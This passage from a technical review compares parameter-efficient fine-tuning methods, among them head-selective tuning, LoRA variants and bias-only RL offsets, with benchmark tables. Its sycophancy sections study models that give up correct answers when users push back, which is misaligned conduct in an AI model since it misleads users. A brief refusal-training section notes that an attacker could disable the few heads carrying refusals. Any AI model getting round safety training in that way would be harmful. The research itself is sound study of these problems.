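4. In each layer, shortlist twice as many heads as there are places. Take the one with the highest score, then keep adding the head whose gradient pattern differs most from those already chosen.

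Luo and colleagues compared this with an ordinary LoRA of the same rank on the query and value matrices of all heads. The main test was ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model has to click on the right part of a screenshot. They varied the image size, and therefore the number of image tokens.

| Model | Method | Trained parameters | 4,195 image tokens | 3,367 | 2,534 | 1,677 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
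| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | untuned | 0 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| | LoRA | 2.52 million | 37.2 | 30.1 | 25.3 | 20.5 |
| | Image-LoRA | 0.63 million | 37.4 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | untuned | 0 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 32.2 |
| | LoRA | 16.38 million | 58.2 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 40.5 |
| | Image-LoRA | 3.01 million | 58.4 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 36.5 |

Image-LoRA scores about the same as LoRA on large images but lower on the smallest ones, by 2.2 points with the 7B model and 4.0 points with the 72B model. The test has only 581 screenshots, and Image-LoRA's lead in the first column is a single screenshot. On questions about text in images and about videos, the two methods score within half a point of each other.

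Selecting heads accounts for little of the parameter saving. Dropping the query matrices alone would cut the 7B model's LoRA parameters from 2.52 million to 0.92 million, 85% of the total reduction. Most of the rest comes from layers with no selected head, which don't need an A matrix.

Image-LoRA also saves little computation overall. With the largest images, it cuts the adapter's training computation from 77 billion operations per example to 16 billion, but one forward pass through the frozen model over about 5,000 tokens takes roughly 70,000 billion. Image-LoRA also can't be merged into the model's weights, because it treats image and text tokens differently.

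Image-LoRA's clearest advantage is that it can't change text-only behaviour, because the edit applies only to image tokens. After training on screenshots, the Image-LoRA model scored 25.55% on GSM8K, exactly the same as the untuned model, while the LoRA model scored 24.79%, a loss of about ten problems. Selecting every head would give the same protection.

Updating the keys as well, which would let training redirect attention to other parts of the image, lowered accuracy at all four image sizes. Updating only the keys gave even lower accuracy. Keys and queries might matter more in arithmetic.

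Luo and colleagues also tested random heads. The table shows accuracy with the 7B model, averaged over the four image sizes.

| Value heads trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9 |
| 28 whose attention best matches the target region | 23.8 |
| 28 random, one per layer | 25.0 |
| 28 random, from anywhere | 25.4 |
| 28 highest-scoring, one per layer | 25.6 |
| 28 by score and layer quota, ignoring diversity | 26.3 |
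| 28 by the full rule | 27.8 |
| All 112 | 27.2 |

Updating random heads gives 83% of the improvement from updating selected heads. With one head per layer, choosing the highest-scoring head instead of a random one adds only 0.6 points. The full selection rule does better, but Luo and colleagues compared its settings on these same screenshots and describe no separate validation set, so its advantage may be partly due to chance.

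Training heads whose attention already falls on the right part of the image worked less well than training random heads. Path patching also selects heads by what they already do, so Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic heads may not have been the best ones to train.

### Located parts against random ones in mathematics

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) located parts of a model that help it reason correctly and compared training only those parts against using LoRA. They had the model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem and found the word at which the incorrect one went wrong. They then searched for the components that, when doubled in strength, most increased the model's preference for the right word over the wrong one, and trained only those components to increase that preference.

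The table shows accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, which consists of school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers. Training and test problems came from the same templates.

| Model | Untuned | Located components | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |

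Training the located components beats LoRA on two models and does worse on the other two. Applying the same training to all components works equally well, so the gains probably come from the choice of training examples. The restriction wasn't needed to preserve general abilities either, since training all components on these examples never lowered scores on MMLU, TriviaQA or TruthfulQA by more than 0.6 points. The study doesn't compare the located components with a random set of equal size.

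Prakash and colleagues report updating 0.17% of Gemma-2-9B's components, but this figure understates the size of the selection because they count each of the model's roughly 600,000 feed-forward neurons as a component. The selection includes roughly half of all the heads' query, key and value matrices. These contain about 600 million weights, more than ten times the number trained with LoRA.

LoRA can also give some layers more parameters than others. Wang and colleagues assigned a higher rank to the layers whose connections changed most during fine-tuning, and they report an average improvement of 2.46% on arithmetic tasks over standard LoRA of similar size. Finding those layers takes extra work because it requires comparing the model at different stages of fine-tuning.

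Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, did compare equal numbers of heads. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. They ranked heads by the length of the gradient on their weights, much as Image-LoRA does, and trained the top half, the bottom half or a random half. These are the mathematics results:

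| Model | Test problems | Untuned | Top half | Random half | Bottom half | All heads | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | like the training set | 26.6 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| | from elsewhere | 70.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | like the training set | 42.4 | 56.9 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| | from elsewhere | 81.4 | 86.6 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 88.2 |

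Random heads score highest on the smaller model, and top-ranked heads score highest on the larger one. When instruction-following and coding are included, the top half beats the random half in 9 of 12 comparisons and the bottom half in all 12. The ranking therefore seems somewhat informative, but the random scores come from single runs, and a random half includes about half of the top-ranked heads. Updating far fewer heads would test the ranking more strictly.

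In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) ran this kind of test on LoRA's parameters instead of heads. They froze the matrix A and trained between 5,000 and 100,000 entries of B, chosen either at random or by how large and consistent their gradients were across examples.

| Training | Model and test | Untuned | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
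| Supervised | Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven benchmarks | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Reinforcement | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| Reinforcement | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Reinforcement | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 56.6 |

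In supervised training, where the model learns from written answers, updating random entries worked nearly as well as updating chosen ones. With the 7B model, even full LoRA gained only 0.6 points, so the choice of entries could make little difference. In reinforcement learning on the Qwen base models, updating random entries produced almost no improvement, while updating the chosen ones matched or came close to full LoRA.

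Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to how consistent gradients are between training steps. In supervised training, gradients keep pointing in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.85, so small steps add up in almost any part of the model. In reinforcement learning the similarity is close to zero, so most steps cancel out and only entries whose gradients keep the same sign make progress. This fits the small advantage of selected heads in Image-LoRA, which used supervised training. Shi and colleagues' random heads may have avoided this problem because half of all heads contain far more parameters.

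The random entries were also in very different places from the chosen ones. About three-quarters of B's entries are in two of the feed-forward matrices, so most random picks land there. In the 7B model, around 80% of the chosen entries are in the attention value and output matrices, and most are in the first five layers. Drawing random entries from the same matrices and layers would show whether the individual entries matter or only the region. Very few of the chosen entries are in the query matrices, at most 3% in the 3B and 7B models, so these gains in mathematics can't have depended much on changing the heads' queries.

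## Sycophancy: tuning selected heads against full fine-tuning

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested one form of it, in which a model answers correctly and then drops the answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The challenge contains no argument, so the model has no good reason to switch. The chat version of Llama 2-13B apologized for 99.9% of its correct answers and abandoned 81.1% of them. For example, it correctly named Everest as the world's highest mountain, then changed its answer to Chimborazo in Ecuador after the challenge.

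Chen and colleagues' remedy, supervised pinpoint tuning, retrains the weights of the heads most responsible for the apology, much as the arithmetic study retrained its calculation heads. They report that it reduces sycophancy more than full fine-tuning does, with little or no harm to other abilities. In later tests, the claim about other abilities has mostly been better supported than the claim about sycophancy, partly because pinpoint tuning sometimes changed the model very little.

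### Finding the heads behind the apology

Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by path patching, as in the arithmetic study, but with pairs of dialogues that differ in one word. The user says "I don't think that's right" in the first dialogue and "I do think that's right" in the second. For each head, they swapped in its output from the second dialogue and measured how much this lowered the model's preference for a reply starting with "Apologies" over one starting with "Yes, I'm sure". Only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. In Llama 2-13B, the strongest head they report is in layer 31, and swapping its output lowered the preference by 5.1%.

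To confirm the ranking, they disabled the top heads one by one. As they disabled more heads, the rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to at least 40%.

This check is important because attention patterns can be misleading. The top heads attend more to the challenge than other heads do (0.46 against 0.15). *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma-3, where the heads whose outputs best reveal sycophancy attend mainly to the later part of the dialogue. But in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing the head whose attention shifted most under sycophantic prompts barely changed the model's output.

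Chen and colleagues built training dialogues from four question sets. In some, the model gives a correct answer and defends it when challenged. In others, it gives a wrong answer and apologizes, so that it doesn't learn to defend every answer. They trained 32 heads in the 7B models, 64 in Llama 2-13B and 192 in Llama 2-70B. In Llama 2-70B and Mistral-7B, where groups of heads share keys and values, they changed only the query and output weights. Across these models, the edits change 34 million to 403 million parameters, which is large compared with head offsets.

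### Results on Llama 2 and Mistral

The table below shows how often the model, after a correct first answer, didn't admit a mistake ("confidence" in the paper) and how often it kept that answer ("truthfulness"). StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and HumanEval has programming problems. The last column measures drift from the original model's predictions on ordinary web text, as in Li and colleagues' comparison.

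| Model | Training | No apology | Correct answers kept | StrategyQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | untuned | 1.4 | 21.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 0 |
| | full fine-tuning | 59.1 | 80.0 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 0.0494 |
| | 32 heads | 70.7 | 80.3 | 43.8 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 2-13B | untuned | 0.1 | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 0 |
| | full fine-tuning | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 | 18.3 | 0.0476 |
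| | 64 heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 | 20.7 | 0.0026 |
| Llama 2-70B | untuned | 0.2 | 23.7 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 0 |
| | full fine-tuning | 65.5 | 86.1 | 56.0 | 45.3 | 8.9 | 0.0560 |
| | 192 heads | 82.5 | 91.3 | 63.8 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 0.0035 |
| Mistral-7B | untuned | 4.7 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 0 |
| | full fine-tuning | 52.5 | 78.5 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 20.1 | 0.1046 |
| | 32 heads | 69.7 | 84.7 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 36.0 | 0.0008 |

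Both methods greatly reduce sycophancy, but tuning selected heads keeps 0.3 to 6.2 points more of the correct answers than full fine-tuning. They differ much more in side effects. Full fine-tuning lowers all 12 general scores, while head tuning never lowers one by more than 2.5 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a change of a few points there is weak evidence of a gain or a loss.

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning seems to come from models failing to answer in the expected format. Mistral scored 8.2% on StrategyQA, where guessing would score 50%, so it probably rarely gave a usable yes or no. Full fine-tuning left Llama 2-13B's MMLU score unchanged at 52.4, which suggests that the model retained its knowledge.

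### Accuracy before and after the challenge

The share of correct answers kept doesn't show how many answers were correct in the first place. Chen and colleagues give both accuracies for two models in their appendix:

| Model | Method | Correct at first | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | untuned | 49.0 | 30.3 |
| | full fine-tuning | 34.3 | 32.1 |
| | 64 heads | 47.0 | 47.6 |
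| | examples in the prompt | 51.0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen-14B | untuned | 56.7 | 38.0 |
| | full fine-tuning | 57.3 | 52.5 |
| | 64 heads | 57.4 | 55.2 |
| | examples in the prompt | 57.5 | 54.1 |

On Llama 2-13B, the fully fine-tuned model kept 84% of its correct answers after the challenge, but its first-answer accuracy had fallen so much that its final accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than the untuned model's. Head tuning raised accuracy after the challenge by 17 points. Its advantage over full fine-tuning is much larger here than it appears from the main results.

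On Qwen-14B, putting examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt worked almost as well as head tuning. The model still apologized nearly every time, but it went back to its original answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt don't help, which is true of Llama 2-13B but not of Qwen-14B.

If all the accuracy figures come from the same questions, they imply that the untuned Llama 2-13B, when challenged, replaced about 41% of its wrong answers with right ones, compared with about 13% after head tuning and about 5% after full fine-tuning. Some of the untuned model's corrections were probably luck, since switching away from a wrong option sometimes lands on the right one. But the drop fits a criticism in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which argues that existing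 remedies, including head tuning, can make models ignore valid feedback and defend wrong answers.

### Learning rates and the damage from full fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on three Qwen models, where full fine-tuning did very little harm. They suggest that Qwen's original training may have made it more robust, but they also used a much lower learning rate for full fine-tuning on Qwen. In the table, general ability is the average change on StrategyQA, GSM8K and HumanEval.

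| Model | Learning rate, full fine-tuning | Correct answers kept | KL divergence | General ability, full fine-tuning | General ability, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.000005 | 80.0 | 0.0494 | −13.7 | +2.3 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.000005 | 84.1 | 0.0476 | −5.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.000005 | 86.1 | 0.0560 | −11.3 | +2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.000005 | 78.5 | 0.1046 | −25.6 | +2.9 |
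| Qwen-7B | 0.0000005 | 81.6 | 0.0017 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.0000005 | 81.3 | 0.0011 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.000001 | 89.1 | 0.0012 | −1.8 | −1.3 |

Full fine-tuning on Qwen used a fifth to a tenth of the learning rate, yet the tuned models kept 81% to 89% of their correct answers, about the same as on Llama 2. Drift was at least 28 times smaller, and the effect on general ability was close to that of head tuning. The untuned Qwen models were less sycophantic, so they needed less change, but much of the damage on Llama 2 and Mistral could still come from a learning rate that was too high. Chen and colleagues chose their settings by a search, and if the search measured only sycophancy, it could have selected rates that harm other abilities. Running full fine-tuning on Llama 2 at the Qwen rates would show whether the learning rate was responsible.

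Mixing in ordinary web text might also help, as it did when Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaMA-7B.

Head tuning also ran for about twice as many updates as full fine-tuning, such as 240 compared with 120 on Llama 2-13B. The longer training could explain part of its lead on sycophancy, but not why it had fewer side effects. Head tuning was still faster despite the extra updates, processing 9.7 examples per second on Llama 2-13B compared with 2.8 for full fine-tuning.

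### Fewer heads, random heads and LoRA

Chen and colleagues varied the number of trained heads on Llama 2-13B, which has 1,600, and trained random sets of 64 heads in five separate runs:

| Heads trained | No apology | Correct answers kept | Correct at first | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 23.8 | 37.5 | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| Top 16 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Top 32 | 70.2 | 76.8 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
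| Top 48 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 47.8 | 46.5 |
| Top 64 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 47.0 | 47.6 |
| Random 64 | 60.1 ± 7.4 | 74.1 ± 4.7 | 49.5 ± 0.4 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| Top 64 and one feed-forward block | 75.8 | 84.8 | 43.6 | 43.9 |

Tuning eight heads is not enough, even though they include the most influential ones. The apology rate stops improving at about 32 heads, but the share of answers kept continues to rise up to 64.

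Tuning random heads produces 81% of the improvement in answers kept and 90% of the improvement in accuracy after the challenge. It also preserves first-answer accuracy slightly better than tuning the selected heads. Chen and colleagues stress that random heads give less consistent results, which is true of the apologies. But the experiment gives little evidence that the choice of heads protects the rest of the model. Evaluating the random-head models on StrategyQA, GSM8K and HumanEval would test this directly.

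The comparison with LoRA raises the same doubt. It also covers only Llama 2-13B:

| What training changes | No apology | Correct answers kept | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 61.6 | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| Weights of 64 heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 70.0 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| LoRA on the 64 heads | 86.3 | 86.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 |
| All weights, then 98.7% of the changes dropped | 60.4 | 84.3 | 61.0 | 26.9 |

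LoRA's rate of keeping correct answers is 7 points lower than head tuning's, but it scores slightly better on both general tests. So a user who wants to avoid side effects doesn't need to find the sycophancy heads. Applying LoRA only to those heads gives the lowest rate of apologies and keeps about as many correct answers as ordinary head tuning, which makes it the best combination in this table.

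The last row uses DARE, which randomly undoes most of the weight changes from full fine-tuning and enlarges the rest to compensate. It leaves about as many changed weights as head tuning does, but the model behaves almost exactly like the fully fine-tuned one. This shows that changing few weights doesn't guarantee small side effects. It doesn't show what happens when training is limited to a few random weights, because DARE is designed to preserve the overall effect of the full update.

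Another experiment suggests that edits confined to heads could be useful for combining separately trained improvements in one model. Chen and colleagues tuned 64 heads related to mathematics in a second copy of Llama 2-13B, which raised its GSM8K score from 33.9 to 43.5. They then averaged the weight changes of the two copies to produce a single model that scored 40.4 on GSM8K and kept 87.7% of its correct answers when challenged.

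### A retest on newer models

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (*Sycophancy under Pressure*, 2025) used two versions of Chen and colleagues' method as baselines on four newer models. One version tunes selected heads, and the other is apparently full fine-tuning. They tested the models on the 1,172 science questions of ARC-Challenge. In these tests, the user challenges the model by proposing a specific wrong answer, as in "I believe it should be A", which puts more pressure on the model than only expressing doubt.

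The table also includes their own method, Pressure-Tune, which trains on dialogues where the model explains why the user's suggestion is wrong. "Resisted" is the share of all questions on which the model didn't adopt the suggested answer. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of all questions on which the model was right at first and resisted.

| Model | Training | Correct at first | Resisted | Correct and resisted |
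|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | untuned | 81.2 | 29.6 | 25.9 |
| | full fine-tuning | 49.3 | 41.9 | 24.0 |
| | selected heads | 81.3 | 53.8 | 47.8 |
| | Pressure-Tune | 82.3 | 85.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | untuned | 89.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | full fine-tuning | 67.8 | 81.1 | 57.2 |
| | selected heads | 89.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Pressure-Tune | 89.6 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | untuned | 79.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
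| | full fine-tuning | 34.0 | 62.8 | 23.0 |
| | selected heads | 77.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| | Pressure-Tune | 80.5 | 60.3 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | untuned | 80.3 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| | full fine-tuning | 39.5 | 51.6 | 21.7 |
| | selected heads | 78.4 | 19.1 | 17.3 |
| | Pressure-Tune | 76.8 | 82.9 | 67.6 |

The side effects follow the original pattern. Full fine-tuning lowers first-answer accuracy by 22 to 45 points, while head tuning lowers it by at most 2.3. But head tuning clearly beats full fine-tuning at resisting the user only on Qwen2.5-3B. It has almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, so the preserved accuracy on those two models doesn't count in its favor.

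The heads that produce an apology may differ from those that adopt an answer named by the user. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies how models follow misleading cues, points to related heads that copy wrong labels or select answer letters. Ranking heads with challenges that name an answer might therefore have worked better. These newer models share keys and values between heads, but that is unlikely to be the only cause, because Mistral-7B and Llama 2-70B do too, and head tuning worked well on both.

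Pressure-Tune also seems to train all the weights, yet it lowers first-answer accuracy by at most 3.5 points. Its learning rate is 0.0000003, even lower than the one Chen and colleagues used for Qwen. It has an advantage in this comparison because its training dialogues come from ARC-Challenge's own training questions and use the same kind of challenge as the test. Still, it is further evidence that training the whole model doesn't necessarily cause severe side effects.

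### Opinion questions on Gemma-2

A model that has learned to stand by its answers may still tailor its opinions to the user. Chen and colleagues tested their tuned Llama 2-13B on questions about language technology, philosophy and politics in which the user first states a view. The share of answers matching the user's view was around 83% before tuning, and fell by only about 2 points with head tuning and 3 with full fine-tuning.

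*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, January 2026) uses the same three question sets to compare pinpoint tuning of 48 heads with its own method, which trains about 3% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, chosen with the help of a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the percentage of answers that side with the user.

| Model | Training | Language technology | Politics | Philosophy |
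|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | untuned | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| | 48 heads | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| | selected neurons | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| | synthetic data | 49.3 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | untuned | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| | 48 heads | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
| | selected neurons | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |
| | synthetic data | 98.6 | 74.6 | 98.7 |

Pinpoint tuning changed almost nothing, and on a separate set of 53 open-ended questions its scores were identical to those of the untuned models. This agrees with the weak transfer that Chen and colleagues found earlier, and the training data can explain it. O'Brien and colleagues trained the heads on factual dialogues in which the user doubts an answer, but trained the neurons on questions that contain a false belief, which are closer to the test.

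The neuron method's results are mixed too. It made both models more sycophantic about politics, although the paper describes an improvement there. Its scores of 50.0 and 50.2 on the smaller model are about what a model would get by choosing between the two answers at random.

Pinpoint tuning did better on Syco-Bench, a set of four tests of deference to the user. It improved results on all four with the 9B model, and both models went along with delusional statements less after pinpoint tuning than after the neuron method. O'Brien and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The study includes neither full fine-tuning nor any test of general ability, so it does not retest the original comparison.

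### A change of prompt on SmolLM3

The second 2026 retest matches the training data much better. In August, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*) trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions and tested it on another 100. They asked each question with and without a statement of the user's opinion, and counted how often the statement changed the model's answer.

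Their own method uses a reward based on the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule for surveys. The model answers each question 64 times and also predicts how people will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than predicted, so training needs no correct answers. They compared this with three methods that do use correct answers:

- **Pinpoint tuning** trained 32 of the model's 576 heads, chosen by path patching.
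- **Synthetic data** trained all heads on the same 1,600 examples.
- **SMART**, the method of Beigi and colleagues, searches for good chains of reasoning and trains on those.

All the methods trained rank-8 LoRA corrections, so pinpoint tuning here means LoRA restricted to selected heads. Mytsyk and colleagues tested each model under two prompts. Under the first, which these three methods trained on, the model only has to give an answer. Under the second, it also has to predict what percentage of people would answer "true".

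| Method | First prompt: changed answers | Correct with statement | Correct without | Second prompt: changed answers | Correct with statement | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 24.0 | 77 | 97 | 26.6 | 73 | 91 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3.0 | 96 | 99 | 19.0 | 61 | 76 |
| Synthetic data | 1.0 | 99 | 98 | 2.0 | 95 | 97 |
| SMART | 17.2 | 78 | 96 | 16.2 | 83 | 98 |

Under the first prompt, pinpoint tuning produced a statistically significant drop in changed answers and rise in accuracy with the statement (p < 0.001 for both). It clearly beat SMART and came close to synthetic data. The truth serum method did about as well, reducing changed answers from 23% to 4%, but at roughly 80 times the training cost of pinpoint tuning. Mytsyk and colleagues ran no significance tests between methods, and differences of a point or two on 100 questions are not meaningful.

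Under the second prompt, the gain largely disappeared. The reduction in changed answers was not significant (p = 0.10), and accuracy fell by 12 points with the statement and 15 without it. The published p-values for these accuracies are 0.964 and 0.998 because they come from one-sided tests for improvement. One-sided tests for harm would give about 0.036 and 0.002. All of the tuned model's answers were readable, so broken formatting didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

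Mytsyk and colleagues blame the combination of few heads and a single prompt format. The synthetic-data run supports this, because it used the same examples and a LoRA of the same rank on all heads, and its gains held when the prompt changed. But pinpoint tuning also used twice the learning rate and did not train the key and value weights. Early in training, the pinpoint-tuned model gave readable answers both with and without the statement on only 37 of 100 validation questions, compared with 92 for synthetic data. The learning rate may have been too high for an edit to so few heads. Each method was run only once, so blaming the restriction to 32 heads would require repeat runs at several learning rates.

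This is the clearest evidence of a side effect from head tuning on sycophancy, and it appeared on the same kind of question the model had trained on. The study didn't test full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether training every weight would have done better or worse. But the result counts against the idea that restricting LoRA to selected heads makes it safer.

### Refusal training

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can also damage its other abilities, but LoRA seems to avoid much of this damage without selecting heads. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that full fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-7B refuse almost all attempts to bypass its safety training, but substantially worsened its reasoning and open-ended writing, even with general data mixed in. LoRA trained only on harmful requests and safe replies gave strong protection with little loss elsewhere. *LoRA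 is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that LoRA avoids the loss of reasoning ability that full fine-tuning causes.

Neither study trains selected heads, so they don't show whether pinpoint tuning would do as well on refusals. Their results make LoRA the baseline it would have to beat, as LoRA already is for sycophancy on Llama 2-13B.

Confining refusal training to a few heads may also leave the model more vulnerable to attack. To make refusals harder to break, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes randomly switching off half of the heads during safety training so that many heads learn to contribute. A model whose refusals depend on 32 heads might score just as well on ordinary tests of safety and general ability, but an attacker would have far fewer heads to disable.

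## Mathematical reasoning with one trained offset per layer

In the original ReFT experiments, adding a fixed vector to the prompt tokens did much worse on arithmetic than LoReFT, suggesting that mathematics needs edits that vary with the input. But in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one fixed offset per layer by reinforcement learning and matched full fine-tuning on six of seven models. The offsets aren't tied to particular heads, so the study tests LoFiT's kind of edit but not its selection of heads.

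### Training on right and wrong answers

Each layer gets one vector, as wide as the residual stream. It starts at zero, and the model adds it to every token at the end of the layer. All the original weights stay frozen. For each problem the model writes N solutions, and a solution earns a reward r of 1 if the correct answer appears in the required box, and 0 otherwise. Training compares each reward with the average for that problem:

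aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_N)/N

Training then makes solution i more likely if aᵢ is positive and less likely if aᵢ is negative, in proportion to the size of aᵢ. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, aᵢ is 0.75 for each right solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore builds on solutions that the model already sometimes finds.

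Sinii and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested on six benchmarks: MATH500, MinervaMath, OlympiadBench, two years of the AIME competition and one year of the AMC. The table shows the average score over all six.

| Model | Offset parameters | Untuned | Layer offsets | Full fine-tuning | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43,008 | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
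| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43,008 | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100,352 | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,352 | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245,760 | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 131,072 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |

On the Llama models, the offsets make up 0.0016% of all parameters, about ten times as many as LoFiT's offsets on 96 heads. Full fine-tuning clearly outperformed the offsets only on the Llama base model, where it did better on all six benchmarks. On the other models, the two methods are too close to rank, because the published error figures cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

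The full fine-tuning baseline could have been stronger. It brought Qwen2.5-7B to 77.3 on MATH500 and 37.2 on OlympiadBench. Sinii and colleagues list scores of up to 82.2 and 47.9 for Open-Reasoner, another group's fully trained version of the same model. Open-Reasoner used a different training recipe, which might have improved the offsets too, but the offsets have only been shown to match the weaker run.

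Some of the gain also has little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems before training and 73.8% after training on GSM8K with one vector per layer. The untuned model could presumably solve many of these problems but didn't put its answers in the required box.

Training so few numbers saves time as well as memory. In reinforcement learning, a separate program usually generates the solutions, and the trainer has to send it the updated weights after every step. For Qwen2.5-14B, sending them took a total of 52 minutes over 314 steps with full fine-tuning and 34 seconds with offsets. LoRA would save most of that time too.

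### Offsets against LoRA

The main experiment has no LoRA baseline, but Sinii and colleagues included one in a smaller experiment, where they trained four models on either GSM8K or MATH and tested each on both. The LoRA had rank 4 and changed only the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's output. Its correction therefore enters the residual stream at nearly the same place as the offset, but varies with the token. On the Llama models, the LoRA has about 2.4 million parameters, 18 times as many as the offsets. The scores below are averages over the four combinations of training and test set.

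| Model | Untuned | Layer offsets | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 | 60.9 | 63.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.0 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.3 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |

LoRA beats the offsets in 13 of the 16 comparisons and scores 2.2 points higher on average across all 16. Sinii and colleagues conclude that offsets fall short where the model needs a correction that depends on the token. When they trained and tested Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, LoRA was still 3 points behind full fine-tuning, so their conclusion that LoRA always closes the gap is not quite right.

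Their explanation also fits Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B poorly. With offsets, that model scored 65.3 on the MATH test problems in this experiment, 5 points below full fine-tuning. In the main experiment, which used different training problems, the same model with the same number of offsets scored 70.8 on MATH500 and slightly beat full fine-tuning. One constant vector per layer can evidently reach that level, so the lower score more likely comes from the training data or settings. The Llama base model is better evidence of a real limit because it fell short in both experiments.

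### How the vectors act

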